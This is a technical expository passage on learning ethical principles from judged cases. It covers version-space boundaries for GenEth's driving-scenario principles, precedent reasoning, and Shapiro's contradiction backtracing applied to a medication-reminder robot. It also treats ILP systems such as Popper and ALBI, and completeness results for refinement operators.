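Letting the language express every possible rule avoids an empty version space, but the program can then no longer learn anything general. In the example of the articles, a language that uses only "and" can express 82 different rules, counting the one that accepts nothing. If rules can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not" in any way, they can pick out any of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of articles, so the right one is certainly among them.

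After the five articles, 2,048 of these rules still fit. For every fitting rule that accepts an unseen article, there is another that rejects it and gives the same answers everywhere else, so the vote is always 1,024 to 1,024. S accepts only the three articles the person has read, and G accepts everything but the two the person declined to read. Mitchell concludes more generally in his chapter that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything new. Candidate elimination's prior assumption is that the correct rule belongs to H.

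GenEth's principles can have as many clauses joined by "or" as the cases require, but GenEth can still generalize because its clauses contain only lower bounds. If a clause accepts one comparison, it also accepts any comparison that is at least as high on every duty, and so does any principle containing that clause. This restriction builds in the assumption that satisfying a duty more never makes an action less preferable. Some moral philosophers would deny this, since something that usually counts in favour of an action may count against it in other circumstances, as when a person takes pleasure in cruelty.

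### S and G for duty differentials

The assumption makes both boundaries easy to work out. Let x be the list of differentials for a new comparison, and let x ≥ p mean that x is at least as high as p on every duty. If any principle fits the cases at all, then

- S accepts x if and only if x ≥ p for some positive case p; and
- G accepts x if and only if there is no negative case n with x ≤ n.

To see why, suppose a principle fits the cases and x ≥ p. The principle accepts p through one of its clauses, and x meets that clause's lower bounds too, so the principle also accepts x. Every fitting principle therefore accepts at least what S accepts. GenEth's language can express S with one clause for each positive case, using that case's differentials as the lower bounds. Now suppose x ≤ n. A principle that accepted x would also accept n, which is negative, so no fitting principle accepts x. G can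 accept every other comparison without breaking the rule that a higher comparison is never worse. Since the scales are finite, some list of clauses expresses G.

There is thus one most specific principle and one most general one. In Haussler's setting, G grew because the learner had to choose between alternatives, and allowing "or" in a principle removes that need. Testing a comparison against either boundary takes only one pass through the stored cases, but writing G out as clauses can still take a lot of space. Suppose 20 duties form ten pairs, with differentials from −2 to 2. Each of ten verdicts favours an action that is 2 better on both duties in a different pair and 1 worse on the other 18 duties. G is then a single principle with 1,044 clauses.

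GenEth's negative cases are always its positive cases reversed. The condition x ≤ −p means the same as −x ≥ p, so G accepts a comparison exactly when S rejects its reversal. A program would therefore need to store only the positive cases.

For the six driving cases, S has five clauses.

| Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm prevention | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | ≥ 2 | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | Case 1, clear lane |
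| ≥ 0 | ≥ 2 | any | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | Case 2, weaving |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | ≥ 2 | ≥ −2 | ≥ 2 | Case 3, hospital |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | any | ≥ 4 | ≥ 0 | Case 5, speeding |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | any | ≥ 0 | ≥ 2 | Case 6, pedestrian |

Case 4, the hay bale, needs no clause of its own. Taking control there is better by 4 on harm prevention and by 1 on collision, with the same loss of autonomy as in the pedestrian case, so anyone who accepts the verdict about the pedestrian must accept this one too.

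G has seven clauses. It accepts a comparison if the differentials are

- at least 1 on collision; or
- at least 1 on lane; or
- at least 1 on harm prevention; or
- at least 3 on speed; or
- at least 1 on speed and −1 on autonomy; or
- at least 1 on speed and −1 on harm prevention; or
- at least −1 on lane, autonomy and harm prevention, and −3 on speed.

### Comparisons that the verdicts leave undecided

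A comparison is undecided if G accepts it and S does not, because some fitting principles then accept it and others reject it. One example is (0, 2, 0, 0, −2), in which one action is better by 2 on lane-keeping and worse by 2 on harm prevention. S does not accept it because it is lower on harm prevention than every positive case, none of which has a negative differential there. G accepts it because it is higher on lane-keeping than every negative case, none of which has a positive differential there. GenEth calls the two actions equally preferable, but the ethicists never made that judgment, and some fitting principles favor one action while others favor the other.

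A more realistic example is a driver who weaves between lanes while speeding to a hospital. Suppose taking control has differentials of (0, 2, −2, 2, −2). Case 2 supports taking control and Case 3 supports leaving the driver alone, but neither is enough to decide the answer. If the driver weaves and greatly exceeds the speed limit for no reason, the differentials are (0, 2, −2, 4, 0), and the verdict on Case 2 is enough to support taking control.

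In the pedestrian case, the principle GenEth had after the first four verdicts would have left the driver alone as the car approached a person in the road. Taking control there has differentials of (0, 0, −2, 0, 2). Neither these values nor their negatives are at least as high in every position as those of any of the four positive cases, so the comparison was undecided. A program that acted only on unanimous answers would have detected that it had no basis for leaving the driver alone.

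GenEth's published principle lies between the two boundaries but matches neither. For example, (0, −2, 2, 1, −2) represents an action that is worse by 2 on both lane-keeping and harm prevention, but better by 2 on autonomy and by 1 on speed. The published principle rejects this action because none of its five clauses applies, while G accepts it through the clause about speed and autonomy. The Andersons describe GenEth's goal as a "most general specification", so the program falls short of that goal here, though most people would probably prefer its answer over a tie.

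The reverse comparison, (0, 2, −2, −1, 2), also shows how cautious S is. The action keeps the car in its lane and prevents harm. In each of Cases 2 and 6, one of these was enough to justify taking control, but neither case involved any loss on speed. Here the action loses one point on speed, so no verdict applies, and under S the two strong reasons do not make up for the small objection.

The next table compares the three principles over the 18,225 combinations of differentials that the six cases allow.

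| Principle | Clauses | Comparisons accepted | Comparisons with a clear winner | All other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 1,645 | 3,290 (18%) | accepts neither direction |
| GenEth | 5 | 15,610 | 5,230 (29%) | accepts both directions |
| G | 7 | 16,580 | 3,290 (18%) | accepts both directions |

S and G have the same clear winners. They differ only on the other 82% of pairs, where neither action ranks above the other under S and every pair is a tie under G. GenEth has the same 3,290 clear winners and adds 1,940 of its own. More than a third of GenEth's definite preferences therefore come from the particular bounds at which its search stopped, rather than from the ethicists' verdicts and the form of the rules. If Anderson and Anderson's learner had reached G, it would have had none of these extra preferences.

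Some of these guesses may be perfectly good, such as the preference for taking control from a mildly speeding driver, who also appears in one of the new questions in the Ethical Turing Test. The version space can mark both this guess and the one about the pedestrian as going beyond the verdicts, but it cannot show which is sensible. Marking guesses is useful when someone is available to answer questions about them, but less useful in a moving car, which has to act even without an answer.

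Undecided comparisons are also the only ones worth asking about, because a verdict on a comparison that S already accepts changes nothing. GenEth's help system suggests types of case that might refine the principle, and the two boundaries would give it an exact test of whether a case could do so. All six driving cases were undecided when the ethicist entered them, so each ruled out some principles. If the pedestrian case had come before the hay bale case, the hay bale case would have ruled out none, although the final boundaries would have been the same.

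S and G will never become identical, however many such verdicts the ethicists give. If two actions score equally on every duty, all their differentials are zero, and S rejects this case while G accepts it, whatever the ethicists have decided about other cases. At best, S and G will disagree only about such ties.

### Verdicts that no principle can fit

The version space is empty if some positive case does not exceed some negative case on any feature, because any clause that accepted the positive case would also accept the negative one.

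Suppose there are only two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. An ethicist prefers an action that is better by 1 on harm and worse by 1 on autonomy, which gives the positive case (1, −1). In another case, the ethicist rejects an action that is better by 2 on harm and worse by 1 on autonomy, which gives the negative case (2, −1). There was more reason to choose the rejected action, because its advantage on harm was larger and its disadvantage on autonomy was the same, and no principle in GenEth's language fits both verdicts.

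GenEth's check for contradictions would not detect this conflict, because the two cases are not identical. The learning procedure would then search for a clause that accepts (1, −1) and rejects (2, −1), and no such clause exists.

Each negative case is a positive one reversed, so every verdict can be written as a positive case. Adding the differentials of every pair of verdicts, including each verdict with itself, then shows whether any principle fits. One does if and only if every total is above zero on at least one duty. In the example, the second verdict is (−2, 1) when written as a positive case, and the two verdicts add up to (−1, 0), so no principle fits both. The 21 totals for the six driving cases are each above zero on at least one duty, so some principle fits them all.

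When the test fails, the ethicist can refine the description of the cases, as with identical ones, or withdraw a verdict. A set of verdicts that passes the test can still be incoherent in other ways. The four MedEthEx verdicts pass even though they imply the circle of three actions described earlier, because the test covers only two verdicts at a time.

Candidate elimination cannot handle a verdict that is only probably right, or scores that are uncertain. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) replaces it with incremental version-space merging, which builds a version space for each new piece of information and intersects it with the current one. The new space can be any set of rules that boundaries can represent, not only the rules that fit one exact case. Hirsh uses this for ambiguous data, inconsistent data and background theories. In the example above, the ethicist might be unsure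 whether the first action is worse by 1 on autonomy or equal on it. The new space would then contain every principle that accepts (1, −1) or (1, 0). Any principle that accepts the first also accepts the second, so this is the set of principles that accept (1, 0). Some of these reject (2, −1), so the conflict disappears. A background theory would also help because GenEth's language does not guarantee that an action is preferable if it is better on one duty and no worse on any other. Adding that assumption to the driving cases would raise the share of comparisons with a clear winner from 18% to about 20%.

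### Verdicts as precedents

Lawyers have long used the same kind of reasoning that defines S. In the common law, a court bound by an earlier decision must follow it if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. This is called reasoning a fortiori, or "from the stronger". The philosopher John Horty's *The Result Model of Precedent* (2004) gave a formal account of it. His *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019) extended his work on precedent from factors that are either present or absent to ones that come in degrees, as duty differentials do. If each ethicist's verdict counts as a precedent, S is the a fortiori rule applied to those verdicts, and the undecided comparisons are the cases that a court could decide either way.

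Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have applied the same idea to machine learning. Wijnand van Woerkom and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning: From Theory to Data*, treat the labelled examples in a data set as precedents. They call a case a "landmark" if no other case forces its outcome. All of the six driving cases except the hay bale are landmarks.

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty bring the idea to machine ethics in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). They propose that a machine's norms should grow as common law does, through particular decisions that different people make as cases arise. One of their examples is a robot childminder. The program does not need to settle on a complete principle in advance, which suits the driving cases because the six verdicts support a few firm conclusions and leave most questions open.

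As in law, a settled answer can also become unsettled. While the duties stay the same, a comparison that S accepts remains accepted when new verdicts arrive, unless those verdicts empty the version space. But a court can distinguish a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference, and an ethicist does much the same by adding a duty. With only the first three duties, the driver speeding to a hospital looks identical to the driver who moves into a clear lane, so the verdict on Case 1 settles both. Once GenEth records speed and harm, the hospital driver is worse by 2 on speed, and the verdict on Case 1 no longer settles the hospital case.

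Courts usually give a reason for their decisions. In the reason model, a second account developed in Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), a precedent establishes that this reason outweighs the considerations on the other side, and later courts must respect that priority. Ethicists give GenEth the relevant features and a verdict, but they are not asked which feature decided it.

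This omission mattered in the hay bale case because GenEth happened to build its clause around collision instead of harm prevention. If the ethicist had also said that a gain of 1 on harm prevention was reason enough, the verdict would have supported a clause that requires a gain of at least 1 on harm prevention, allows no loss on collision, lane or speed, and allows any loss of autonomy. Taking control in the pedestrian case satisfies that clause, so adding this one reason would have settled what the four verdicts alone left open.

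## How Shapiro's Model Inference System finds the clause to blame

When a theory leads to a false conclusion, Shapiro's Model Inference System queries an oracle about the steps that led to it and uses the answers to identify a false clause. These queries are similar to asking ethicists which reason decided a verdict, which GenEth never does.

### The model inference problem

Shapiro treated learning as the search for a theory of an unknown model. In logic, a model determines which statements of a language are true. The learner receives a stream of facts about the model, each pairing a statement with the value "true" or "false", and must find a finite theory that accounts for them.

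Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng, in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference*, state the problem with two languages. L_o contains the statements whose truth the learner can observe, and L_h contains the clauses it may use in a theory. If M is the unknown model, the task is to find a finite theory T in L_h such that

{α in L_o : T ⊢ α} = {α in L_o : α is true in M}.

In other words, T must prove every observable truth and no observable falsehood. This requirement is stricter than Richards and Mooney's definition of correctness, which covers only the given examples.

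Their example is addition. The learner might hear that 2 + 1 = 3 is true and that 1 + 0 = 0 is false. There are infinitely many facts of this kind, but two clauses account for all of them:

- x + 0 = x
- x + (y + 1) = z + 1 ← x + y = z

For an ethical theory, the observable statements would be verdicts on particular cases, and the model would contain the right verdict on every case, including cases nobody has considered yet.

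Shapiro's system modifies its current theory, which lets it skip many wrong theories without testing them. A learner could instead list all possible theories and output the first one that fits the facts so far. Kawasaki, Shinohara and Arikawa (1990), in *Model Inference Using Bidirectional Refinements*, call this the most naive method and point out that it is inefficient.

### The main loop

The system responds differently depending on whether a theory is too strong, meaning it proves something false, or too weak, meaning it fails to prove something true.

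```
T := { contradiction }
repeat forever
    read the next fact and add it to the record
    repeat
        while T proves a recorded falsehood
            find a false clause in T by contradiction backtracing
            remove that clause from T and mark it as discarded
        while T fails to prove a recorded truth
            add refinements of discarded clauses to T
    until T is right about every recorded fact
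    output T
```

The system uses a fixed procedure to generate refinements, which are slightly more specific versions of a clause. The loop starts with a contradiction because every other clause follows from it and is therefore more specific.

Suppose the first fact is that 2 + 1 = 3. The contradiction proves it, so the theory does not change. The next fact is that 1 + 0 = 0 is false. The contradiction also proves that 1 + 0 = 0, so the system discards the contradiction. The theory is now empty and cannot prove that 2 + 1 = 3. The system might then add the clause "x + y = z for any three numbers", which proves that 2 + 1 = 3 but also that 1 + 0 = 0, so the system discards it too. The system replaces it with narrower clauses, and after enough facts the theory may consist of the two clauses above.

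The system reads one fact at a time, but it has to keep all the old ones because a change that fixes one answer may make another wrong. Wogulis (1994), in *An Approach to Repairing and Evaluating First-Order Theories Containing Multiple Concepts*, remarks that many researchers would therefore not call it incremental. The system also keeps a list of the clauses it has discarded, whereas GenEth keeps only the cases.

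A contradiction is an odd starting point for someone who already has a program or a code of rules that nearly works. Kawasaki and colleagues propose starting with a program similar to the one wanted, then widening and narrowing its clauses. In their example, they widen the clauses of a program that adds one item to the end of a list, then narrow one of them, to get a program that joins two lists. According to Wogulis, Shapiro's system can also start from a program the user supplies, which is how an ethicist would probably want to use it.

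### Contradiction backtracing

When a theory proves a falsehood, at least one of its clauses is false, since true clauses and true facts lead only to true conclusions. But the proof may involve many clauses, and a false one may be used many steps before the conclusion.

Contradiction backtracing finds it by walking through the proof. Picture the proof as a tree with the false conclusion at the top. Below each statement are the conditions of the clause that produced it. The system then proceeds as follows:

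1. Start at the false conclusion.
2. Ask the oracle whether the statements directly below are true.
3. If one of them is false, move down to it and go back to step 2.
4. If all of them are true, or there are none, stop. The clause that produced the current statement is false.

Each move goes one level down a finite tree, so the walk must end. It ends at a clause whose conditions are all true and whose conclusion is false. That combination refutes an "if … then" rule, so no change elsewhere in the theory could make the clause correct.

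For example, a theory might contain the correct clause x + (y + 1) = z + 1 ← x + y = z and the mistaken clause x + 0 = 0. Together they prove that 2 + 1 = 1, which the proof derives from 2 + 0 = 0. The oracle says that 2 + 0 = 0 is false. Since that statement doesn't depend on any others in the proof, the clause that produced it, x + 0 = 0, is the mistaken one. If the system had instead deleted the clause that produced the final conclusion, it would have lost the correct one.

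The oracle has to judge only particular statements, not general rules. In an example from *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011), a faulty sorting program turns the list [1, 3] into [3, 1]. Four yes-or-no answers about particular results, such as whether sorting [3] should give [3], are enough to locate the rule with the wrong comparison sign, and the programmer does not need to see the code. This division of labour should suit ethicists, since Anderson and Anderson expect them to agree about many particular cases and use a program to find the general principle.

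### How many questions it takes

Wogulis gives the maximum number of questions that each of Shapiro's two methods needs. If the system goes through the proof statement by statement, it may have to ask about all n statements. Shapiro's improved method, divide-and-query, needs at most on the order of b log n questions, where b is the largest number of branches below any statement in the proof tree.

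At each step, divide-and-query asks about a statement that has roughly half of the remaining tree at or below it. If the statement is false, the system keeps only that part of the tree. If it is true, the system removes that part and continues with the rest, which must contain a false clause. The removed part may contain one too, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a true conclusion.

Suppose a false conclusion rests on a chain of 15 intermediate statements, each of which follows from the next. Any of 16 clauses could be false, and working down from the top could take 15 questions. Asking about the eighth statement first leaves eight clauses whichever way the oracle answers, and three more questions leave one. This halving doesn't work when the tree is wide and shallow. If a clause has ten conditions with nothing beneath them, each answer of "true" rules out only one condition, so all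 ten questions may be necessary. This limitation matters for ethical rules, which are more likely to be wide than deep.

Insa and Silva compared single stepping with Shapiro's divide-and-query on 28 programs, treating each step of each computation in turn as the faulty one. On average, single stepping needed questions on about 51% of the steps and divide-and-query on about 15%. The difference depended strongly on the size of the computation. In the largest, which had 4,619 steps, single stepping needed about 2,300 questions and divide-and-query about 13. In the smallest, which had five steps, the two methods needed nearly the same number.

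Insa and Silva also show that Shapiro's method, long thought optimal, is not quite optimal. One reason is that, when dividing the tree, it counts a statement the oracle has already rejected. Their corrected method lowers the average only from 14.6% to 13.3%, but it also accepts weights for how likely each step is to be wrong. An ethicist could use these weights to ask first about the rules that seem most doubtful.

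### A robot that reports too much

The Andersons have described, in Scientific American, a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medication. As AZoRobotics reports, it backs off when a patient refuses something like a painkiller, but may insist, or report the refusal to a human overseer, if the patient cannot do without the drug. Its principle compares duties in a single step. Suppose that someone instead wrote the rule about reporting in two layers:

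- **Notification clause:** notify the overseer ← the patient refuses, serious harm is likely
- **Harm clause:** serious harm is likely ← the patient misses a dose

A patient refuses a painkiller and misses the dose. The harm clause proves that serious harm is likely, and the notification clause then proves that the robot should notify the overseer. The ethicist judges that it should not, so the theory is too strong and one of its two clauses is false.

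The refusal and the missed dose are on record, so only the statement that serious harm is likely is in doubt. If the ethicist says it is not likely, the harm clause has a true condition and a false conclusion, and the system discards it. If the ethicist says that serious harm is likely but that the robot should still keep quiet, both conditions of the notification clause are true and its conclusion is false, so the system discards that clause instead. A second patient shows how this could happen.

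| Patient | Should the robot notify? | Is serious harm likely? | False clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a painkiller for a mild headache | No | No | Harm clause |
| Refuses a heart drug after agreeing with a doctor to end all treatment | No | Yes | Notification clause |

In both cases, the theory gives the same wrong answer for the same two reasons, and the ethicist corrects it with the same verdict. The cases differ only in the answer about serious harm.

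Without that answer, a program could repair the theory in either place. After the painkiller case, it could add the condition "the patient cannot do without the drug" to either the harm clause or the notification clause. Both repairs give the same answers about when to notify, but they differ on whether missing a painkiller is likely to cause serious harm. That difference matters as soon as another rule uses the concept. For example, if the robot also repeats its reminder every ten minutes whenever serious harm is likely, repairing the notification clause would not stop it from repeating reminders about the painkiller.

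Wogulis ran into this problem with A3, a theory revision system that works without an oracle. He gave it a damaged set of rules for deciding whether former students have to make payments on their loans. In the correct rules, students count as continuously enrolled if they have never left school and are at least part-time students. Part-time students are those taking more than five units. A3 typically moved "never left school" into the definition of a part-time student. The revised rules were just as accurate about loans, but Wogulis notes that no expert would accept that definition of a part-time student. He recommends also giving the system examples of the intermediate concepts, such as particular people who are or are not part-time students.

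A3 uses trial assumptions instead of questions. It looks for a statement whose truth value, if changed, would correct the wrong answer. This does not identify a single statement in the painkiller case, because the wrong answer disappears either if serious harm is unlikely or if notifying is wrong despite serious harm.

### When the theory proves too little

Once the system discards the harm clause, it can no longer prove that serious harm is ever likely. A diabetic patient now refuses insulin, and the ethicist says the robot should notify the overseer. The theory cannot prove this, so it is too weak.

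For such failures, Shapiro's system asks about the statements it tried and failed to prove, looking for one that is true but that no clause can establish. Here it asks the ethicist whether serious harm is likely. If the ethicist says yes, the theory needs a new clause about harm, perhaps a refinement of the discarded one, such as "serious harm is likely if the patient misses a dose and cannot do without the drug". If the ethicist says no, the theory needs another clause about notifying the overseer. For example, a patient might refuse a vitamin in the belief that the staff are poisoning the food, and the overseer should hear about that even though missing the vitamin does no harm.

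These questions can be harder to answer than those about false conclusions, because the oracle may have to supply a solution and not just judge one. For addition, for example, it might have to say what 2 + 0 equals. According to Wogulis, the worst case takes on the order of b × d questions, where d is the depth of the deepest proof and b is here the largest number of solutions that any intermediate statement has. He also mentions a third kind of error, in which a program never stops running, which can happen with recursive rules like the one for addition but not with the robot's two clauses.

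### Why GenEth does not need the questions

A GenEth principle has no intermediate statements. Each condition compares a duty differential with a number, and the record of the case shows whether it is true. If a clause accepts a negative case, its conditions are true but its conclusion is false, so the verdict is enough to show that the clause is false. If two clauses accept the case, both are false.

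This would allow a smaller repair than GenEth makes. After the first four driving verdicts, GenEth's principle had three clauses: "lane ≥ 1", "collision ≥ 1", and "lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ −3". Suppose the next verdict is the one about the pedestrian. Its negative case has differentials of 0 on collision, lane and speed, 2 on autonomy and −2 on harm prevention. Only the clause with three conditions accepts this case, so Shapiro's loop would discard that clause and keep the other two.

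Raising the discarded clause's bound on harm prevention from −3 to −1 excludes the new negative case and still accepts the driver who moves into a clear lane. But no narrower version of that clause can accept the pedestrian's positive case, because taking control there scores −2 on autonomy. A clause that accepts it has to be a refinement of the most general clause, which an earlier verdict had refuted. One such refinement is "harm prevention ≥ 1". With these two additions, the principle has four clauses and fits all five verdicts. The example shows why Shapiro's system keeps a list of every clause it has discarded, not only the latest.

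GenEth can skip the intermediate questions because the ethicist has already answered them by entering scores, such as a score for how serious a harm is. In the later eldercare robot, a decision tree produces the scores instead. If that robot does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in the principle or in the tree, and knowing that the action was wrong doesn't show which. Someone would have to check whether the scores were right, which again means asking how serious the harm is.

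### Codes of ethics and their middle layers

Written codes of ethics depend heavily on intermediate concepts. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, quote a customer service code that promises to share customers' details only on a "need-to-know" basis and to keep all correspondence "easy to understand, professional and accurate". They argue that such terms are too open to interpretation to apply by deduction, and that experts cannot write intermediate rules for every situation. They therefore learn the detailed rules from judged cases.

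In one example from Dyoub and colleagues, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. From three replies that someone had labelled unethical and two labelled acceptable, the program learned that a reply is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is not relevant. Dyoub and colleagues gave the program facts stating which slogans are sensitive and which replies are relevant. In a working system, the program might have to infer these facts from other rules. If it then labelled an acceptable reply unethical, a manager would have to say whether the reply was relevant before anyone could tell which rule was false.

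The word "not" adds a complication. A program of this kind treats a reply as irrelevant if it cannot prove that the reply is relevant. If its definition of relevance is too narrow, it may therefore condemn too many replies. Wogulis reports that Shapiro's system handles this by switching between its two sets of questions whenever it passes through a "not".

A more serious difficulty is that the oracle must, as Wogulis stresses, know the intended meaning of every concept in the theory. A programmer usually knows what each part of a program should do, but it is less clear that there is a fact about whether harm is "serious" or "likely" that ethicists already know. Ethicists may also agree on a verdict for different reasons. One might think that missing a painkiller does no serious harm, and another that untreated pain is a serious harm but the patient is entitled to choose it. Both would tell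 the robot not to notify the overseer, but the first ethicist's answer refutes the harm clause and the second's refutes the notification clause. The Andersons require consensus on cases, but a layered code would also require consensus on the reasons.

Some later debuggers accept "I don't know" as an answer and, as Insa and Silva explain, ask about another statement. In a long proof this may be enough. The robot's theory has only one intermediate statement, so if the ethicist cannot answer, either clause could still be the false one. A wrong answer is worse, because the system then discards a true clause and nothing prompts it to restore that clause.

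### Learning from failed hypotheses

Researchers in inductive logic programming still build on the idea that a failed theory is informative. The best-known recent system is Popper, which Cropper and Morel's *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) introduced and named after the philosopher whose account of science Shapiro had followed. Without questioning an oracle, the system generates a complete theory, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into a constraint on what it may generate next.

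The constraints use the generality ordering, much as Mitchell's boundaries do. When a theory proves a negative example, Popper rules out every more general theory, since those prove it too. When a theory fails to prove a positive example, Popper rules out every more specific theory, since those also fail to prove it. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) emphasizes that neither kind of constraint removes a theory that fits all the examples. Cropper and Morel's paper also describes a third kind, which can remove some theories that fit but never the best ones.

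Popper thus rejects whole theories, while Shapiro's system rejects single clauses. In the painkiller case, Popper would rule out every theory that contains both of the robot's clauses, without deciding which clause was false. It also looks for the smallest theory that fits the examples, so it preserves intermediate concepts poorly. Given only the verdicts on the painkiller and the insulin, the smallest rule would be "notify the overseer if the patient cannot do without the drug", which mentions neither refusal nor serious harm.

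Later versions of Popper search more efficiently. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes a version that saves any small theory that proves at least one positive example and no negative ones, then tries to combine the saved theories into one that covers all the positive examples. The paper adds a step that shrinks the set of candidates before the search begins. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) adds constraints to Popper so that it does not waste time on equivalent candidates.

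Two projects from 2026 connect Popper's approach to large language models. In one of them, *Reason Popper-ly*, Popper learns a table of how relations combine, which could record, for instance, that a mother's brother is an uncle. A program then uses the table to check the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. Like backtracing, this examines intermediate statements, but it uses learned rules instead of the oracle.

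In *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the theories and a Prolog program tests them. The model then receives a description of what went wrong, including whether the theory was too general or too specific and some of the examples it got wrong. With each of three language models, ALBI solved all 30 benchmark tasks, as Popper did. It averaged 1.4 to 1.7 rounds, compared with Popper's 6.8, but took at least four times as long. When Benterki and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as "parent" with arbitrary labels, ALBI still solved every task, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds. Unlike Popper, ALBI is not guaranteed to search the whole space of theories.

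One of the tasks, about analysing computer programs, had no negative examples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a correct theory for it in one round. But when ALBI had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro simplify a theory for the same task, the model turned a correct rule into an incorrect one, and the simplified theory still passed every test. An oracle could have rejected the rule by judging one of its conclusions false, but ALBI does not consult an oracle.

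## How a rejected clause is replaced

After discarding a false clause, Shapiro's system tries slightly narrower versions of it. This was easy in the pedestrian example, where raising one bound of a GenEth clause from −3 to −1 was enough. Clauses about people and the relations between them are harder to narrow, and Shapiro's general procedure for doing so turned out to have a gap.

### Three ways to narrow a clause

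Suppose a learner starts with the clause "action A is wrong", which applies to every action. A refinement operator can narrow it in three ways:

- Add a condition. "A is wrong if B harms X" applies only if some action harms someone.
- Unify two variables. Replacing B with A gives "A is wrong if A harms X".
- Substitute a term for a variable. Replacing X with a particular person gives "A is wrong if A harms Carla".

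Repeating these steps produces more interesting rules. For example, unifying X and Y in "A is wrong if A harms X and A breaks a promise to Y" gives a rule that applies only when the person harmed is also the person who received the promise.

The usual test of generality for such clauses is subsumption. Treat a clause as the set of its conclusion and conditions. Clause C subsumes clause D if there is a substitution θ for C's variables such that

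Cθ ⊆ D.

The rule about X and Y subsumes the rule about one person, because replacing Y with X turns the first into the second. A clause always implies the clauses it subsumes, but it may also imply clauses it doesn't subsume. For example, "if a number is on the list, so is the next number" implies "if a number is on the list, so is the number two places later", because you can apply the first rule twice, but no substitution turns the first rule into the second. Researchers mostly use subsumption because it is easier to work with than implication.

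Two clauses that look different can subsume each other. "A is wrong if A harms X and A harms Y" means the same as "A is wrong if A harms X", because X and Y may be the same person. A clause is "reduced" if it has no redundant parts of this kind. A learner that considers only reduced clauses avoids testing the same rule in different forms.

### What an operator should guarantee

Write ρ(C) for the clauses that an operator generates from C in one step. The operator is

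- locally finite if ρ(C) is always finite and computable;
- complete if it can get from any clause C to every strictly narrower clause, or to an equivalent of it, in finitely many steps; and
- proper if every clause in ρ(C) is strictly narrower than C.

Esposito, Semeraro and colleagues (2000), in *Multistrategy Theory Revision*, call an operator with all three properties "ideal". An operator that is not locally finite may never finish listing its options. An incomplete operator may never reach the right clause, however many cases the learner sees. An improper operator is less serious, but it wastes time because it can return a clause equivalent to the one just discarded, which will accept the same negative case.

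### The gap in Shapiro's operator

Shapiro's general operator uses the three kinds of step above but keeps a result only if it is reduced. He claimed that it could reach every reduced clause from the contradiction his system starts with, but Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng showed that it cannot reach some of them.

In one of their examples, with everyday words in place of their symbols, the learner has the first of these clauses and needs the second:

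- x deserves thanks ← x helped Ann
- x deserves thanks ← x helped Ann, y helped z, z helped y

The second clause also requires two people to have helped each other. If the operator adds only "y helped z", the result is not reduced, because the clause already says that x helped Ann, which implies that someone helped someone. Adding only "z helped y" fails for the same reason. The two conditions narrow the clause only together, but the operator adds one condition at a time.

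This example shows that the operator cannot always get from one clause to a narrower one. Another shows that it cannot reach some clauses even when it starts from the contradiction. That example describes two people who help each other and three people who help one another in a circle. Removing a link from either circle leaves a chain that the other circle makes redundant. Every clause one step away is therefore non-reduced, and the operator may not pass through non-reduced clauses.

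Niblett (1993), in *A note on refinement operators*, independently found a different counterexample. He concluded that designers have to either trade completeness against efficiency or restrict the language.

Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng's solution is to add redundant conditions temporarily. Their operator gets to the second clause about Ann as follows:

1. Expand "x helped Ann" to "x helped Ann, y helped z, u helped v", which has the same meaning.
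2. Replace u with z, giving "x helped Ann, y helped z, z helped v". This is narrower, because someone must have both received help and given it.
3. Replace v with y, giving "x helped Ann, y helped z, z helped y".

Within any fixed limit on the number and size of a clause's parts, the new operator can provably get from a reduced clause to every narrower one. Generating the expanded versions takes time, but the program can delete them right after use. An earlier operator by Philip Laird is also complete, but it keeps redundant clauses in the search. In one small example, it generates seven clauses from a redundant one, and four of them are still equivalent to the clause the learner was trying to narrow.

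### Why no operator has all three properties

The limit on size is essential. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng (1994) prove in *Existence and Nonexistence of Complete Refinement Operators* that no refinement operator for unrestricted clauses under subsumption is locally finite, complete and proper at once.

Their proof uses circles again. Let C be a clause that requires two people to help each other. Let D₁ also require a circle of three people, D₂ a circle of nine, D₃ a circle of 27, and so on. A longer circle narrows C less, because going around a circle of three people three times counts as a circle of nine. Writing ≻ for "is strictly more general than", this gives

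C ≻ … ≻ D₃ ≻ D₂ ≻ D₁.

The circles have odd lengths because you could trace an even circle by going back and forth between the original two people, so it would add nothing to C. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng show that no clause strictly narrower than C is at least as general as every D.

Any operator that is locally finite and proper generates from C a finite list of clauses, all strictly narrower than C. Each clause on the list therefore fails to be at least as general as some D, and as every later D, since the later ones are more general. Because the list is finite, there is some D for which all its clauses fail. The operator cannot reach that D from C, so it is not complete.

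This proof needs only one relation between two things, such as "helped", and an unlimited supply of variables. Laird's operator avoids the problem because it is not proper.

Another solution is to require different symbols in a clause to stand for different things, an assumption called "object identity". A circle of three people then no longer counts as a circle of nine, and "A harms X and A harms Y" means that A harms at least two people. *Locally finite, proper and complete operators for refining Datalog programs* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1996) presents four operators that have all three properties under this assumption. Datalog is a language with variables and relations but no function symbols.

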